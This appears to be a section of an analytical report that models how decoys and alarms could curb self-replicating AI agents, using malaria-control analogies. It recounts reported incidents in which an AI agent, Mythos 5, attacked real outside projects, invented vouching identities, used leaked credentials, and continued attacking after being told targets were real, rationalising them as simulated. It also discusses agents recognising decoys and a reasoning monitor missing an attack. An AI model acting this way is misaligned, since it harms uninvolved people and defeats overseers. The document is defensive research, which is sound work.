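*AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that pass from one AI agent to another, calculates reproduction numbers with and without removal. Without removal, it multiplies five contacts by success rates of 40 to 84 per cent and gets 2.0 to 4.2, which counts the infections from a single round of contacts. When it includes a 5 per cent chance of clean-up per round, the figures rise to between 21 and 32, because an infected agent has many rounds in which to infect others. Only the calculation with removal resembles R as used here.

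Now add decoys that absorb a share q of all attempts (the capture share) and from which no copy can spread. Contact with a decoy leads to the shutdown of the copy that made it with probability δ. An attempt is then a copy's last with probability m + (1 − m)qδ, which is the ordinary risk plus the risk of an alarm for copies that escape the ordinary one. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by this probability, and a share 1 − q of them go to real hosts, so

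R = (1 − q)s / [m + (1 − m)qδ].

If decoys absorb a tenth of attempts and never raise an alarm, R falls only from 2 to 1.8. If half of contacts with decoys raise an alarm that leads to a shutdown, R falls to 0.52, because the shutdowns also cut the average number of attempts from 50 to 14.5.

The capture share that brings R down to 1 is (s − m) / [s + (1 − m)δ], which gives the last column of the table.

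| Alarm probability δ | Attempts per copy at q = 10% | R at q = 10% | Capture share needed for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.80 | 50% |
| 2% | 45.5 | 1.64 | 34% |
| 10% | 33.6 | 1.21 | 14.5% |
| 50% | 14.5 | 0.52 | 3.8% |
| 100% | 8.5 | 0.31 | 2.0% |

On a network with 100 real hosts and equally attractive decoys, 100 decoys give a capture share of 50 per cent, and four give 3.8 per cent.

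An alarm helps most when copies would otherwise survive for a long time. If defenders already removed a copy after one in five attempts, each copy would make five attempts on average, and if 40 per cent of attempts succeeded, R would again be 2. The same decoys and alarm would lower it only to 1.5, because a copy seldom meets a decoy in five attempts.

The formula also assumes that a copy runs the ordinary risk m on every attempt, including attempts on decoys. If defenders notice a copy only when it attacks a real host, silent decoys don't lower R, because the copy survives long enough to make up for the attempts it wastes on them.

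Malaria control in parts of India has a similar weakness. *Increasing the potential for malaria elimination by targeting zoophilic vectors* (Waite, Swain and colleagues, 2017) studies villages where mosquitoes often bite cattle and mostly rest in cattle sheds, while health workers spray insecticide only in homes. A mosquito that bites a cow misses a chance to spread malaria but also avoids the insecticide. In the paper's model, R for such mosquitoes stayed above 1 at every feasible level of treatment in homes, but a modest increase in mosquito deaths around cattle could bring it below 1.

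### When agents recognise decoys

Recognition lowers the capture share. Let q now be the share of decoys among the hosts that a copy considers. The copy skips a fraction v of the decoys (the recognition rate) and a fraction f of the real hosts (the false-rejection rate). The share of decoys among the hosts it actually attacks is

q′ = q(1 − v) / [q(1 − v) + (1 − q)(1 − f)],

and q′ replaces q in the formula for R. Take q = 10 per cent and δ = 50 per cent, and suppose that the copy never rejects a real host and that skipping takes no time.

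| Recognition rate v | Share of attacks that hit decoys | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.52 |
| 19% | 8.3% | 0.61 |
| 65% | 3.7% | about 1 |
| 97% | 0.3% | 1.84 |

The rates used here come from Cordeiro and colleagues, who found that agents recognised public honeypots 19 per cent of the time without special guidance and 97 per cent of the time with it. If replicators recognised decoys as well as the guided agents did, decoys would lose nearly all their benefit.

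If a copy can skip a host without delay, being very suspicious lowers its R only slightly. A copy that also rejected half of all real hosts would have an R of 1.71, assuming it never ran short of candidates.

But inspection usually takes time, during which defenders may remove the copy. Suppose inspecting a host takes a fraction c of the time of a full attempt. If a copy accepts a fraction a of the hosts it inspects, it inspects 1/a hosts for every one it attacks, and the ordinary risk per attack rises from m to about m(1 + c/a). With c = 0.2 and v = 97 per cent, R falls from 1.84 to 1.53. False rejections now reduce R substantially as well, to 1.24 if the copy rejects half of the real hosts.

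Inspecting hosts helps a copy spread only when there is an alarm. Without one, a copy that inspects every host has an R of about 1.6, while one that attacks everything has 1.8. With the alarm, R is 1.53 for the copy that inspects and 0.52 for the one that attacks everything. Xie and colleagues point out that an agent may spend much of a limited budget probing decoys as well as attacking them, so a decoy can use up some of that budget even when the agent correctly rejects it.

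Models of insecticide-treated bed nets contain the same trade-off between repelling and killing. In *An Epidemiological Model of the Effects of Insecticide-Treated Bed Nets*, a more repellent net protects the person under it better but kills fewer mosquitoes, and more mosquitoes go on to bite people without nets. *Examining the impact of larval source management and insecticide-treated nets* simulates nets that drive away 90 per cent of mosquitoes before the insecticide can act, and very repellent nets can leave more mosquitoes alive than less repellent ones. A decoy that copies of the agent recognise is like a very repellent net, because its alarm can't affect copies that stay away.

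### Decoys that only take up time

A decoy without an alarm can still use up part of a copy's limited life. Let τr be the time a copy spends on a real host and τd the time it spends on a decoy. The average attempt then takes (1 − q)τr + qτd, and a share 1 − q of attempts are on real hosts. Compared with a copy that meets no decoys, the number of real attempts in a given time falls by the factor

(1 − q)τr / [(1 − q)τr + qτd] = 1 / [1 + (q/(1 − q))(τd/τr)].

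If an attempt on a decoy takes as long as an attempt on a real host, the factor is 1 − q. *A model for mosquito-borne epidemic outbreaks with information-dependent protective behaviour* makes the same assumption about mosquitoes, that an attempted bite takes as long on a protected person as on an unprotected one. If an agent leaves a decoy at once, the factor is close to 1 and the decoy has almost no effect.

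If real hosts held an agent as long as the rule-based honeypots did in tests by Vero and colleagues, decoys with a language model would hold it about 2.6 times as long as a real host. If these decoys received a tenth of attempts, R would fall from 2 to 1.55. To bring R down to 1 with the same share of attempts, they would have to hold each copy nine times as long as a real host does.

For very long delays, the factor underestimates R. If a decoy held a copy forever, the factor would give an R of zero. In fact the decoy would work exactly like a perfect alarm, and R would be 0.31, as in the first table. R stays above zero because the copy makes some real attempts before it meets its first decoy. The error is small for a delay nine times as long as a real attempt. If the ordinary risk is constant over time, a direct calculation gives an R of 1.04 for that delay, where the factor gives 1.

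*Once bitten, twice shy* describes a similar complication for mosquitoes. In the standard model, R is inversely proportional to the average length of the feeding cycle, but this doesn't hold in other models of biting with the same average length.

If a copy runs no risk of removal while it waits, delay only lengthens each generation and leaves R unchanged.

### How much leakage a decoy can allow

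A decoy from which copies can attack other machines is another type of host, with its own column in the spread matrix. Let n be the number of onward attempts by a copy on a real host, and nd the number by a copy inside a decoy. The chance of entry is s for a real host and sd for a decoy. If copies in both places send a share q of their attempts to decoys, the matrix is:

| | Made by one copy on a real host | Made by one copy in a decoy |
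|---|---|---|
| New copies on real hosts | n(1 − q)s | nd(1 − q)s |
| New copies in decoys | nqsd | ndqsd |

Every copy divides its successors between real hosts and decoys in the same proportions, wherever it sits. The columns are therefore multiples of each other, and the largest eigenvalue is the sum of the two diagonal entries:

R = (1 − q)ns + qndsd.

Without decoys, R would be ns, so decoys without an alarm reduce R only if ndsd is below ns. In the example ns is 2, so if a decoy always lets a copy in, decoys reduce R only if that copy makes fewer than two onward attempts on average.

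This limit is strict because a decoy is easy to enter. If decoys took 10 per cent of attempts, five onward attempts per captured copy would raise R to 2.3, and the 50 attempts of an ordinary host would raise it to 6.8. Getting R below 1 would require an even stricter limit. If decoys took 60 per cent of attempts, the defender could allow only one onward attempt for every three captured copies.

With an alarm, captured copies can make more onward attempts before R reaches 1. At q = 10 per cent and δ = 50 per cent, R is 0.52 + 0.1nd even if the alarm stops only the copy that made the contact and not its successor in the decoy. R then stays below 1 with up to four onward attempts per captured copy.

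Defenders may want to use this room to let some attempts through, since missing network traffic can give a decoy away, as Bridges and colleagues note. If letting three attempts through kept the recognition rate at 19 per cent, R would be 0.85. If a sealed decoy led copies to warn each other until the rate reached 97 per cent, R would be 1.84. But the three attempts would hit real machines, some of which might belong to other people.

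A defender could instead let captured copies attack only other decoys. If each copy made ten such attempts and all succeeded, the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix would be 10, even though no captured copy could reach a real host. R should then count only copies on real hosts.

### Which hosts decoys should imitate

When there are two types of real host, the effect of decoys depends on which type they resemble. Suppose a copy on a lax host (type A) makes 50 attempts before defenders remove it, and a copy on a guarded host (type B) makes 10. Copies send 80 per cent of their attempts to type A hosts, where 4 per cent succeed, and 20 per cent to type B hosts, where 1 per cent succeed.

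| | Made by one copy on A | Made by one copy on B |
|---|---|---|
| New copies on A | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| New copies on B | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The columns are again multiples of each other, so R is 1.60 + 0.02 = 1.62. Sealed decoys that imitate A and take 40 per cent of the attempts aimed at A multiply the first row by 0.6, and R falls to 0.98. Decoys that take 40 per cent of the attempts aimed at B lower R only to 1.61.

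Part of this gap arises because more attempts are aimed at A. But even if each set of decoys captured 8 per cent of all attempts, R would be 1.46 with decoys like A and 1.61 with decoys like B. An attempt on A is four times as likely to succeed as one on B, and a copy on A makes five times as many attempts. Capturing an attempt on A therefore prevents, on average, 20 times as many attempts by the next generation of copies.

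An alarm almost removes this difference. If half of decoy contacts led to a shutdown, R would be 0.50 with decoys that imitate type A and 0.55 with decoys that imitate type B. A shutdown removes the host of the copy that made the contact, whichever type the decoy imitates, and most copies are on type A hosts, where they would otherwise have survived for a long time. A defender with good alarms can therefore imitate whichever type makes decoys hardest for agents to recognise, while one without alarms should imitate the hosts from which copies spread most.

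Malaria models also favour protecting the places with the most transmission. *Revisiting the Basic Reproductive Number for Malaria* simulates a population in which mosquitoes bite some people much more than others. Protecting the most-bitten 10 per cent with nets or indoor insecticide reduced transmission about as much as protecting a random 70 per cent.

### When copies switch to other hosts

Decoys can change where copies send the rest of their attempts. If decoys that look like lax hosts made copies wary of type A, and they sent only 30 per cent of their attempts there and 70 per cent to type B, R would fall from 1.62 to 0.67 without any captures. An outbreak that began on a lax host would then produce a total of about four copies, including the first.

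The owners of guarded machines might still object, because each copy would aim 3.5 times as many attempts at them as before. Mosquito repellents can shift bites similarly. *Do Topical Repellents Divert Mosquitoes within a Community?* reports that in villages where 80 per cent of people used repellent, the homes of non-users had over four times as many resting mosquitoes.

Displacement towards lax hosts is worse. If decoys that imitate guarded machines led copies to avoid type B altogether, all attempts would go to type A, and R would rise by 23 per cent, from 1.62 to 2.

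Fairbanks, Baylis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying vector diversion effects in zoonotic systems*, found the same effect in a model of West Nile virus. Mosquitoes spread the virus among birds and also infect people, who are usually dead-end hosts, meaning they don't pass it on. If a repellent protected every dead-end host completely, the mosquitoes would bite more birds, and transmission among birds would rise by up to 23.4 per cent.

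In their model, the increase would disappear if the product killed just 2 per cent of the mosquitoes it would otherwise repel, before they fed. In the AI example, the same would happen if 2.4 per cent of displaced attempts led to the copy being shut down. The figures are close by coincidence, but a small risk matters in both cases because a mosquito or a copy faces it repeatedly.

### The closest mosquito model

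A mosquito trap that smells of people is a better model of a sealed decoy than cattle are, because cattle feed the mosquitoes, whereas a sealed decoy gives a copy nothing. *Potential Benefits, Limitations and Target Product-Profiles of Odor-Baited Mosquito Traps* (Okumu, Govella and colleagues, 2010) treats such traps as "pseudo-hosts", which mosquitoes attack like any other host but get no blood from. Every mosquito that attacks a trap dies, so the traps correspond to sealed decoys with a δ of 100 per cent.

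They also calculated trap coverage the same way as the capture share, multiplying the number of traps by how readily mosquitoes find and attack each one, then dividing by the total for all traps, people and cattle. They assumed that a trap attracted four times as many mosquitoes as a person, as a prototype had in Tanzania, and that putting traps where mosquitoes were densest would multiply each trap's effectiveness by another factor of four.

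With these values, 20 well-placed traps in a village of 1,000 people and 1,000 cattle would take about 24 per cent of attacks by *Anopheles gambiae*, which rarely bites cattle, but only 7 per cent if they were spread evenly among the people. Even the well-placed traps would take only 11 per cent of attacks by *Anopheles arabiensis*, because this species also has many cattle to choose from. Similarly, a decoy absorbs a smaller share of attempts when the network has more other machines that agents tend to target.

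Transmission fell steeply as coverage rose. Depending on the mosquito species and where the traps stood, 20 to 130 traps per 1,000 people had the same effect as giving treated nets to half the population. Traps work at such low coverage because the malaria parasite takes 11 days to mature in a mosquito. The mosquito has to attack hosts several times during those days and may meet a trap each time.

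Okumu and colleagues also recommend putting traps well away from homes. The smell attracted mosquitoes over long distances, but when a trap and a person were in the same hut, mosquitoes that had followed the smell preferred the person. A decoy could similarly lead an agent to a part of the network where it finds a better, real target.

Malaria transmission takes two bites on people, so untreated cattle can reduce it more than silent decoys would reduce AI replication. Transmission depends on the square of the share of bites that go to people, as *Vector bionomics and vectorial capacity as emergent properties of mosquito behaviors* explains. If animals took 10 per cent of bites and changed nothing else, transmission would fall by 19 per cent, while silent decoys with the same capture share would lower R by only 10 per cent.

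Attractiveness also works differently in malaria. *Is a reproduction number of one a threshold for Plasmodium falciparum malaria* divides people into groups that mosquitoes bite at different rates. A group's rate affects both how many of its members catch malaria and how many mosquitoes they infect, so people who attract many mosquitoes are also good sources of infection. On a computer network, how often a host is targeted is separate from how well it spreads infection, so a decoy can have high attractiveness and almost no quality.

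Models disagree about whether untreated livestock protect people, mainly because the animals can increase the number of mosquitoes. A sealed decoy doesn't increase the number of agents in this way. Saul's simulations showed that cattle can keep mosquitoes alive. *Controlling Malaria Using Livestock-Based Interventions* predicts that animals protect people if the number of mosquitoes stays the same. If it grows, they protect people only when they are numerous and accessible enough to draw off the extra bites, or when few mosquitoes were dying in search of a host to begin with. *Where are the horses?*, a study of a midge-borne horse disease, likewise finds that the effect of other animals depends on the midges' preferences and on whether midge numbers grow with the number of hosts.

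*Zooprophylaxis as a control strategy for malaria* lists eight modelling studies of livestock as a control method. One recommends making the animals more attractive to mosquitoes and treating them with an insecticide that doesn't repel the insects. The equivalent for a defender is an attractive decoy with an alarm that agents can't detect.

### What a single value of R leaves out

R is an average, so an outbreak that begins with a single copy can die out by luck. In the one-type example, the chance of this is 49 per cent without decoys, even though R is 2, and 55 per cent with silent decoys that absorb a tenth of attempts. If ten copies start independently, the chance that all ten lines of descent die out is below 0.3 per cent in both cases.

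Some AI agents can spread an attack far more than others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes experiments in which an attack passed between agents through their memories. Over 12 runs, 53 per cent of the 318 infected agents never infected another, while the most active 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of transmissions, and one agent infected 19 others directly. This unevenness was partly because agents infected late had few uninfected agents left to reach.

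In the two-type example with R at 0.98, an outbreak would average 54 copies if it began on a lax host and about 12 if it began on a guarded one. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of matrix for unsafe behaviour that passes between AI sessions, with model families as the types. It warns that shared prompts and model versions can make failures occur together.

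Such clustering can make an average recognition rate misleading. With a recognition rate of 50 per cent, a capture share of 10 per cent and a δ of 50 per cent, the formula gives an R of 0.83. This is right if each copy recognises a random half of the decoys. But if all copies run the same model, they may all recognise the design or all miss it, with a 50 per cent chance of each. R is then 2 in the first case and 0.52 in the second, so half of all outbreaks can sustain themselves.

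The formula also assumes that an alarm stops a copy at once. If the copy could make 10 more attempts after the alarm, R would be 0.76 instead of 0.52. With 20 more it would be 0.95, and with 24 it would pass 1. At an hour per attempt, the defender would have a little under a day to stop the copy and keep R below 1.

Some copies will be on machines that the defender can't trace or has no right to touch. Suppose an alarm never stops these copies but stops half of the others. R is 1.8 for the first group and 0.52 for the second, so it exceeds 1 overall if more than 37 per cent of new copies are out of reach. Using an average δ in the formula would hide this. If 40 per cent of copies were out of reach, the average δ would be 30 per cent and the formula would give 0.73, but the true R would be 1.03.

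Copies that share what they learn may also become more successful as their number grows. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that work together on each attempt to add members to their population. If the agents don't cooperate, the population grows only if each agent's chance of success, multiplied by the number of agents added per successful agent, exceeds the share of agents lost during an attempt, regardless of the population's size.

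When agents cooperate, their chance of success rises with their number. In the model, the population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it, which is called a strong Allee effect. In one example, 16 agents have a 10 per cent chance of success, growth requires a 20 per cent chance, and each doubling of the population is assumed to reduce the chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent of its value. The critical size is then about 463 agents.

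Alarms would raise the critical size by increasing losses. In the same example, losses 10% higher would raise it from 463 to about 950 agents, and losses 50% higher would raise it to about 21,000. The increase is this large because extra agents help little in this example, and it would be smaller if they helped more.

Crawley and Tanaka keep the fraction of agents lost constant, but they note that a larger population may face a higher risk of detection. A shared alarm would have this effect. Suppose decoys absorb a tenth of attempts and never stop an individual copy, but each contact has a 1 per cent chance of revealing something that lets defenders remove every copy. R is still 1.8, but each copy touches a decoy five times in its life on average, so 20 copies make about 100 contacts and have a 63 per cent chance of triggering the removal of every copy. After 60 copies, the chance is 95 per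 cent.

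## Costs, side effects and failures of decoys

In the calculations above, decoys reduce spread mainly by raising alarms. But honest visitors can also set off alarms, the person who receives an alarm may have no power to stop the copy, and an intruder can even use a decoy for its own purposes.

### When honest agents trigger the alarm

Honeypots rely on the premise that only intruders have a reason to touch them. This holds fairly well for people, because an employee with a working password seldom goes looking for another. But an AI agent that works for an honest company may read every page it can reach and try whatever looks useful.

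In one of Ghifiardi's tests with several agents, a legitimate agent based on a model with 4 billion parameters used a planted key even though its instructions contained the correct one. The agent had opened the debugging page, where the planted key seemed to have leaked, and it lost its access when it used that key. In another test, a legitimate agent based on a larger model saw the planted key and did not use it. These tests show that legitimate agents sometimes take bait, but two agents are too few to estimate how often, and both models were small.

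Even a low rate of false alarms matters if honest agents greatly outnumber intruders. Suppose 10,000 honest agents and one intruder visit a service each day. If one in a thousand honest agents uses the planted key and the intruder has a 95 per cent chance of using it, the service gets about 11 alarms a day, and the intruder causes only about 9 per cent of them.

Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating the use of bait as strong evidence but not proof, and responding in ways that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block his system placed on the client that had used the key. In the example, honest agents would lose a total of two and a half hours of access a day to such blocks. Permanent blocks would shut out about 300 honest agents in a month.

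A short block does little by itself against a replicator. A copy that needs an hour for each attempt loses only 15 minutes, so the defender has to use that time to find out what caused the alarm. A later version of Ghifiardi's system renews the block at each new alarm.

A narrow block also works only if the system can tell clients apart. If it identifies them by network address, one agent's mistake can cut off a whole office that shares one address. An intruder who could forge alarms could also get legitimate clients blocked. Ghifiardi's system accepts only signed alarms less than 30 seconds old, and in tests it rejected forged and repeated alarms.

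Mistakes are harder to undo in the defence that Roh and colleagues built, because their router never moves a visitor back from the isolated copy to the real application. A customer mistaken for an attacker would go on using a fake service. They tested for such mistakes with a harmless program that followed links, and the router never classed it as a confirmed attacker in 117 runs. The router flagged it as suspicious twice, both times because the application's own links were broken. But unlike real users, the program didn't log in, search or upload anything. Roh and colleagues advise operators to expect some false positives and keep a way to release clients.

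An agent can also do harm when its operator is honest. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that some agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against people and organisations outside the tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

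If Mythos 5 had touched a decoy, the alarm would have been useful even though the agent was working for a safety institute. An alarm is evidence of what an agent did, but defenders can learn little from it about who sent the agent or what they wanted.

### Decoys that help the intruder

Defenders often neglect decoys after installing them. In an internet scan for *Bitter Harvest*, Vetterl and Clayton (2018) found that 27 per cent of honeypots imitating SSH, a standard service for remote logins, had gone 31 months without an update. Only 39 per cent of the SSH honeypots included improvements from seven months earlier. These figures don't cover other types of honeypot and may have changed since 2018.

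Vetterl and Clayton could recognise these honeypots from a single message, because the ready-made communication software in them behaved slightly differently from the systems they imitated. They concluded that updating the honeypots with small patches wouldn't hide them.

An outdated decoy can also harm other people. Cordeiro and colleagues note that older versions of Cowrie, the honeypot that Reworr and Volkov modified, have a known flaw that lets an intruder flood other systems with traffic.

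Cordeiro and colleagues also examined the code of three popular honeypots and found weaknesses in all of them. They disabled one without triggering its monitoring and made another report false information. They found a gap in Cowrie's containment, but an unrelated fault prevented them from reaching anything through it. They reported the weaknesses to the maintainers before submitting their paper.

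The first of these failures is especially hard to notice, because a disabled decoy raises no alarms, just like a working decoy that no intruder has found. A defender therefore needs to test regularly, from another machine, that each decoy still responds properly and raises alarms.

Professional security systems can fail in a similar way. Anthropic describes a test in which Mythos 5 reached the internet through a configuration error and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that run new packages in isolation to check whether they are dangerous. One machine leaked its access credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

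Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the AISI incident, when a member of the public who had become suspicious ran the agent's code in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical paper reproduced in Willison's blog post *Incident Report* (2026). AISI found no resulting harm.

These machines let hostile software run in isolation, as high-interaction honeypots do, though they weren't honeypots. The safest decoy holds nothing that works elsewhere, because a working credential would increase leakage.

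### From an alarm to a shutdown

An alarm lowers R only if somebody can find and stop the copy that triggered it. Ghifiardi's lockout took about 0.3 seconds, and 0.27 seconds in an earlier version, but each figure is a single measurement of how fast a defender can block access to its own system, not of how fast anyone can stop the copy.

The AISI incident is one example of how long a real shutdown takes, although the alarm didn't come from a decoy. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

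The difference between a one-hour delay and a three-day delay would matter greatly with a replicator. In the previous section's example, where defenders had a little under a day to stop a copy, R is 0.55 with a one-hour delay and 1.50 with a three-day delay.

AISI could act within an hour because it controlled the machines. A company whose decoy catches a copy usually knows only the address the attack came from and has to ask someone else to act.

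| Who receives the alarm | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the occupied machine | Disconnect it | May not be watching, especially at home |
| Cloud provider | Switch off a machine it rents out | Has no control over other machines |
| Company that hosts the model | Close the account that the copies use | Can't stop copies that run their own weights |
| Software platform | Remove malicious code and fake accounts | Leaves the copy running |
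| National agency | Warn owners and combine alarms from many networks | Usually depends on owners to act |

Cloud providers may be in the best position to run decoys, because they can place them among their customers' machines and switch off a rented machine that attacks one. Vetterl (2019) reports in *We know where you live* that well-known cloud providers hosted most of the honeypots found in the 2018 scan. The providers did not necessarily run these honeypots or receive their alarms.

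Software platforms have also responded quickly. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, and GitHub, where programmers share code, helped AISI remove what the agent left behind and notify the users it had contacted. In Britain, AISI encourages organisations to join the National Cyber Security Centre's free Early Warning service, which tells them about suspected attacks on their networks. Such a service could pass on alarms from decoys, but the networks' owners would still have to act on them.

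### Liability and striking back

A defender who can't reach the owner of an attacking machine may want to take over the machine instead. Mantis can do this by tricking the attacking agent into running a command. When the attacker is a replicator, the machine probably belongs to an earlier victim, so the defender would be breaking into an innocent person's computer.

The law generally treats striking back through a decoy as a crime. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to gain access to a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, and Parliament included no exception for private victims who strike back. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts authorised investigations by law enforcement but not private counter-attacks. A 2017 bill in Congress would have protected some private counter-attacks, but it didn't become law. A defender might argue that the agent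 ran the defender's command by itself, but the machine's owner hadn't authorised the agent either.

Ghifiardi's approach avoids this problem because a defender is normally allowed to refuse requests to its own service. A defender is also normally allowed to disconnect its own machines and to report an address to the company that hosts it.

Research on other people's decoys raises legal questions. For *Counting Outdated Honeypots*, Vetterl, Clayton and Walden (2019) sent commands to thousands of machines they didn't own to find out how old the software on SSH honeypots was. Walden is a law scholar, and the three argue that this was lawful. Their argument concerns systems whose owners want strangers to enter, so it wouldn't cover a defender who enters a victim's computer to remove a copy of an agent.

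Liability for damage done from a decoy is less clear and varies between countries. Under negligence law in Britain and the United States, much would depend on whether the operator could foresee the harm and had taken reasonable care. A defender who builds a machine for intruders to enter can hardly claim that the break-in was unforeseeable, so the defence would have to rest on the precautions taken. Running software that had not been updated for 31 months would be hard to justify.

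### How decoys could affect what AI systems believe

If decoys became common, AI agents would more often be right to suspect that a machine was a decoy. This could make them more cautious, or it could make them less restrained, because attacking a fake target seems to hurt nobody.

In August, AISI couldn't say when its agents had understood that their actions were real, or how far they had believed they were in a fictional test. In the institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 had often described the maintainer it attacked as simulated. It often inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and in one answer it described him as a target that the designers of an exercise had planted. The file was poor evidence, because a real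 programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same one.

Mythos 5 had therefore mistaken a real person's project for bait and used this to justify attacking it. It made a similar mistake in the PyPI incident, where it took the security companies' scanners for scripted parts of the exercise. Widespread decoys would make such explanations more plausible, and could also mislead the systems that monitor agents. A monitor Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

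It is less clear that the belief caused the attacks. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent, as before. Järviniemi and colleagues made 16 changes to the model's notes, each suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 then usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in every run. Even with an added instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

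Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring whatever conclusion let it finish the task. If they are right, decoys would give such a model another excuse but might not change its behaviour much.

There is also evidence that suspecting a test could make agents more cautious. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which a cybersecurity task was difficult and attacking an outside software project offered a way round it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, while the later Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers can't tell whether the newer models behave better in general or only when they suspect a test. If they do so only when they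 suspect a test, widespread monitored decoys might keep them careful in more places.

Suspicion doesn't always have this effect. In the same scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent. In an earlier AISI study, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) think the model's awareness of the simulation may have driven some of this behaviour.

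The two effects may depend on what an agent suspects. It has less reason to hold back if it thinks its target is fake and more if it thinks somebody will judge its conduct, and a decoy could raise either suspicion. None of these studies varied the number of decoys on a network and measured how agents then treated the real machines, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger. The newer models' caution may also come from their training, and a replicator built on a model without such training might hold back only to avoid capture.

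Clear notices could reduce the danger to real systems. When Anthropic added a line saying that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence to the task saying that anything not listed was out of scope, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50.

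Decoys would complicate the use of such notices on real machines. Agents would have reason to stop relying on the notices if decoys carried them too, but could identify decoys by the missing notice if they didn't.

### What enough decoys would cost

Roh and colleagues typically paid $2.00 to $2.40 per application for planning. At that price, the total cost of designing decoys depends on how many a defender needs for a given capture share. If decoys are as attractive as real hosts, a defender with H real hosts needs qH/(1 − q) decoys for a capture share of q.

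The table uses the capture shares that brought R down from 2 to 1 in the previous section's example. It compares a company with 100 hosts to the 1.8 million misconfigured internet-connected devices that Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis found by scanning the internet. Most of these devices probably couldn't run a capable model, but a copy of the agent could run on one and use a model hosted elsewhere.

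| Alarm probability δ | Capture share needed | Decoys for 100 hosts, and cost of plans | Decoys for 1.8 million devices, and cost of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 ($200–240) | 1.8 million ($3.6–4.3 million) |
| 10% | 14.5% | 17 ($34–41) | 305,000 ($610,000–730,000) |
| 50% | 3.8% | 4 ($8–10) | 71,000 ($140,000–170,000) |

Planning the decoys would take the company little time. At 7 to 16 minutes each, 100 separate designs would take between 12 and 27 hours if the planning agents worked on one at a time. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the plans covered fake pages and credentials for a single application, and a decoy host needs a whole machine.

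Running the decoys costs more than planning them. If each needed a small rented server at $5 a month (an invented price), 71,000 decoys would cost about $355,000 a month, more than twice the one-off cost of the plans. A decoy that ran a real language model to convince a replicator would need far more expensive hardware. Staff also have to update the decoys and investigate alarms. Four decoys that raise ten false alarms a day may cost a company more in wages than in computing.

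Some defences also cost more with each attack, so an intruder could raise the defender's costs by attacking repeatedly. In the extended version of Roh and colleagues' defence, the language model that added decoys during an attack typically cost $1.80 to $1.90 per run, nearly as much as the original plan.

The open internet has far fewer decoys than the numbers in the table. Srinivasa and colleagues found 8,192 honeypots in their scan, about 0.45 per cent of the honeypots and misconfigured devices together. Even if half of all contacts with them led to a shutdown, they would lower R only from 2 to 1.79. If each were nine times as attractive as a real device, about 7,800 would bring R down to 1, slightly fewer than the scan found. But their many separate owners would have to make them that attractive and pass every alarm to someone who could stop the copy.
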